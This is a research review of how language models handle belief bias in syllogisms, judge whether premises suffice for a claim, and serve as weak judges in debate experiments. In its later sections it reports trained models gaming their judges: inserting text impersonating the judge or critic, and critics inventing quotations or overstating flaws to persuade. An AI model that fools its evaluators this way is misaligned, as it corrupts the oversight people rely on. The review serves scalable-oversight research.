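In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. One argument was that cars have engines because everything with an engine needs oil and cars need oil. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since things without engines might need oil too. Twelve of the models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points across the models, but was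 under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for the weakest.

These gaps may partly reflect a general tendency to reject arguments, rather than the influence of belief. The researchers also made versions of the arguments with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and they counted the resulting conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in which logic and belief agreed were invalid, while 58 of the 78 in which they conflicted were valid. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, which would look like a belief bias of 52 points. The small gaps for the best models are therefore more informative than the large ones for the weakest.

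In 2026, research teams competed to reduce this bias in a shared task called SemEval-2026 Task 11. The task measures a *content effect*, which averages the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and the difference between plausible and implausible ones. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula for the final score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

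A model that is usually right but relies on plausibility therefore loses much of its score. Some parts of the task also require models to pick out the premises a conclusion depends on. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that trains a model on arguments generated by a rule-based program, to teach it to separate validity from plausibility.

Arguments of this type, called *syllogisms*, have two premises and a small number of possible forms, so a computer program can check them without judgment. A debate could use such a program for any step that fits one of the forms. Most steps in ordinary arguments don't fit, so a judge has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

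### Do these premises add up to the claim?

Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, studied almost the same question that an inference challenge raises. They had language models propose two or three premises for each of a set of claims about science and about facts from Wikipedia. Raters then judged whether proving the premises would be enough to prove the claim, given a particular question as context.

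In one example, the claim was that a 2005 film featured the actor Frank Vincent, known for *The Sopranos* and for several mob films by the director Ralph De Vito. The premises were that Vincent was in the 2005 film, that he was in *The Sopranos* and several mob films, and that De Vito directed several mob films. They didn't establish that De Vito directed the mob films Vincent was in, so they scored 3 out of 5, below the 4 needed to count as sufficient.

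Only 27% of the models' decompositions were sufficient, though most of the others probably looked reasonable at first sight. Two raters scored each decomposition and agreed 79% of the time. In two earlier datasets, where the instructions simply asked whether the reasoning went wrong, raters agreed 70% and 61% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.53 for the new ratings and 0.34 and 0.31 for the earlier ones.

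Weir and colleagues achieved this by writing a list of more than 30 conditions that determined the score. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to human error, such as overlooking a condition. Debaters could predict a judge's rulings better if the judge followed a detailed standard that everyone had seen in advance. But the raters were four of the paper's authors, who had developed the conditions together, and they still disagreed in about a fifth of cases. Judges with less practice might well disagree more often.

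The two sets of claims also illustrate why a judge has to assess the inference separately from the truth of the premises. For the science claims, raters considered whether the premises were true and found no sufficient decomposition of a false claim, as expected, since a false claim can't have a sound decomposition. For the Wikipedia claims, raters ignored whether the premises were true and found some decompositions of false claims sufficient. In those cases, the challenger should attack a premise.

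The best model scored 66 out of 100 on the science claims and 56 on the Wikipedia claims, on a measure that penalised accepting bad decompositions more than rejecting good ones. GPT-4, using the raters' instructions, accepted 90% of the sufficient decompositions of science claims, but 45% of all the decompositions it accepted were insufficient. A much smaller model, trained on GPT-4's ratings, accepted only 57% of the sufficient ones, and 32% of all those it accepted were insufficient. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current judges can do. But the difference between the two models shows that a judge that is less prone to accepting bad decompositions can be more prone to rejecting good ones.

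### When a weak judge hears a critic

The experiments described so far had no challenger that could explain a flaw. In 2026, several groups ran experiments in which one model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged the whole solution rather than a single inference.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and later added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's solution, and the judge then decided whether it was correct. They mainly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its own solution without a critic.

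The table reports macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. If 61% of the solutions were correct, a judge who approved everything would be right 61% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Judge sees only the solution | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
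| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

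Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight cases as successes for debate over consultancy. In one of the five, the gpt-oss models on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, so debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided argument but added nothing else. In the other four, judges also did better with debate than with the solution alone, and debate mostly helped them reject wrong solutions.

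Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Two of the weaker judges tended to summarise the critic instead. On code, the critic's objections seem to have made the gpt-oss judge check less, when they should have made it check more. It did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

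Even the judges that benefited may have relied heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it correctly identified, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. This drop may be partly because critics make more mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues thought the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Reviewers found that when this judge reached a correct verdict on code, it had nearly always done its own checking. The published rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what the judge did when a critic misled it.

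Relying on the critic worked fairly well here because the critic was free to agree with a correct solution. In an adversarial debate, the challenger is rewarded for persuading the judge that the proponent is wrong, so a judge who trusted every objection would rule against honest proponents too. One commenter on the later post made the related criticism that the protocol was closer to an elaborate way of grading answers than to an adversarial debate.

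### When the critic learns to persuade

Training gives the critic time to learn what persuades a particular judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the critic learned, through reinforcement learning on debates about mathematics, to exploit the weaker judge with spurious criticisms. Success was again measured by the accuracy of whole proposed solutions, which the training still improved.

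Google DeepMind's researchers got a better result in their own experiment, as long as they limited the length of the critiques. Training by debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. It also kept the judge's verdicts closely related to the correct answers for much longer.

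Without a critic, the model learned to insert text impersonating the judge or a critic, and it did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Over the same period, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the model stopped impersonating anyone, though it still took mathematical shortcuts.

The critic learned to point out steps that the solution had skipped or failed to justify, and these objections convinced the judge. They are close to inference challenges. But the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Even after accepting that a step was faulty, the judge might have to solve the problem to decide who should win. The researchers noted that solving it is much harder than spotting a local error. In a recursive debate,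 the judge could stop at the faulty step, because the proponent would lose for failing to support the claim.

The critic also made objections with less substance. It complained about ambiguous wording and used bold type and capital letters. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers wrote that it insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply made up for much of this, and training under the weakened judge then produced solutions almost as accurate as training under the normal judge without a reply.

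Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that replies made no difference to their judges. Their debaters had not trained against the judge, so the judges had less need of someone to expose invented quotations. Replies may matter more when training has taught the critic to bluff.

In a further test, the Google DeepMind researchers trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to judge accurately whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when its task was to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspected that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent. This is a problem for any inference challenge, because it suggests that a challenger can know an argument is wrong and still struggle to convince the judge.

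In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied a substitute for training that needs fewer resources. They generated many solutions to each problem and picked those the judge rated highest. On programming problems, this raised the judge's ratings but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but choosing the most persuasive critiques made almost no further difference. The main tests covered only 28 problems, and the researchers scored whole solutions.

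They also noticed that a critic without private reasoning often announced and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust it. A challenger disputing an inference would probably do better to work out the gap privately and state it once, as in "the ranges leave out 11".

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares debates in which the challenger can dispute only the subclaims with debates in which it can also dispute the inference. Arcadia Alignment's researchers said they wanted to study protocols that split a problem into simpler subclaims.

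Weir and colleagues' Wikipedia claims could be used for such a comparison, because the raters judged whether the premises were sufficient without considering whether they were true. Researchers could select false claims with true but insufficient premises, then show some judges an objection to the inference and others only objections to the premises. To measure how often judges reject good steps, they would also need true claims with sufficient premises and a dishonest challenger who disputes the inference anyway. If half the claims in each group were believable and half were not, the results would also show whether explaining the gap in the inference is enough to overcome belief bias.
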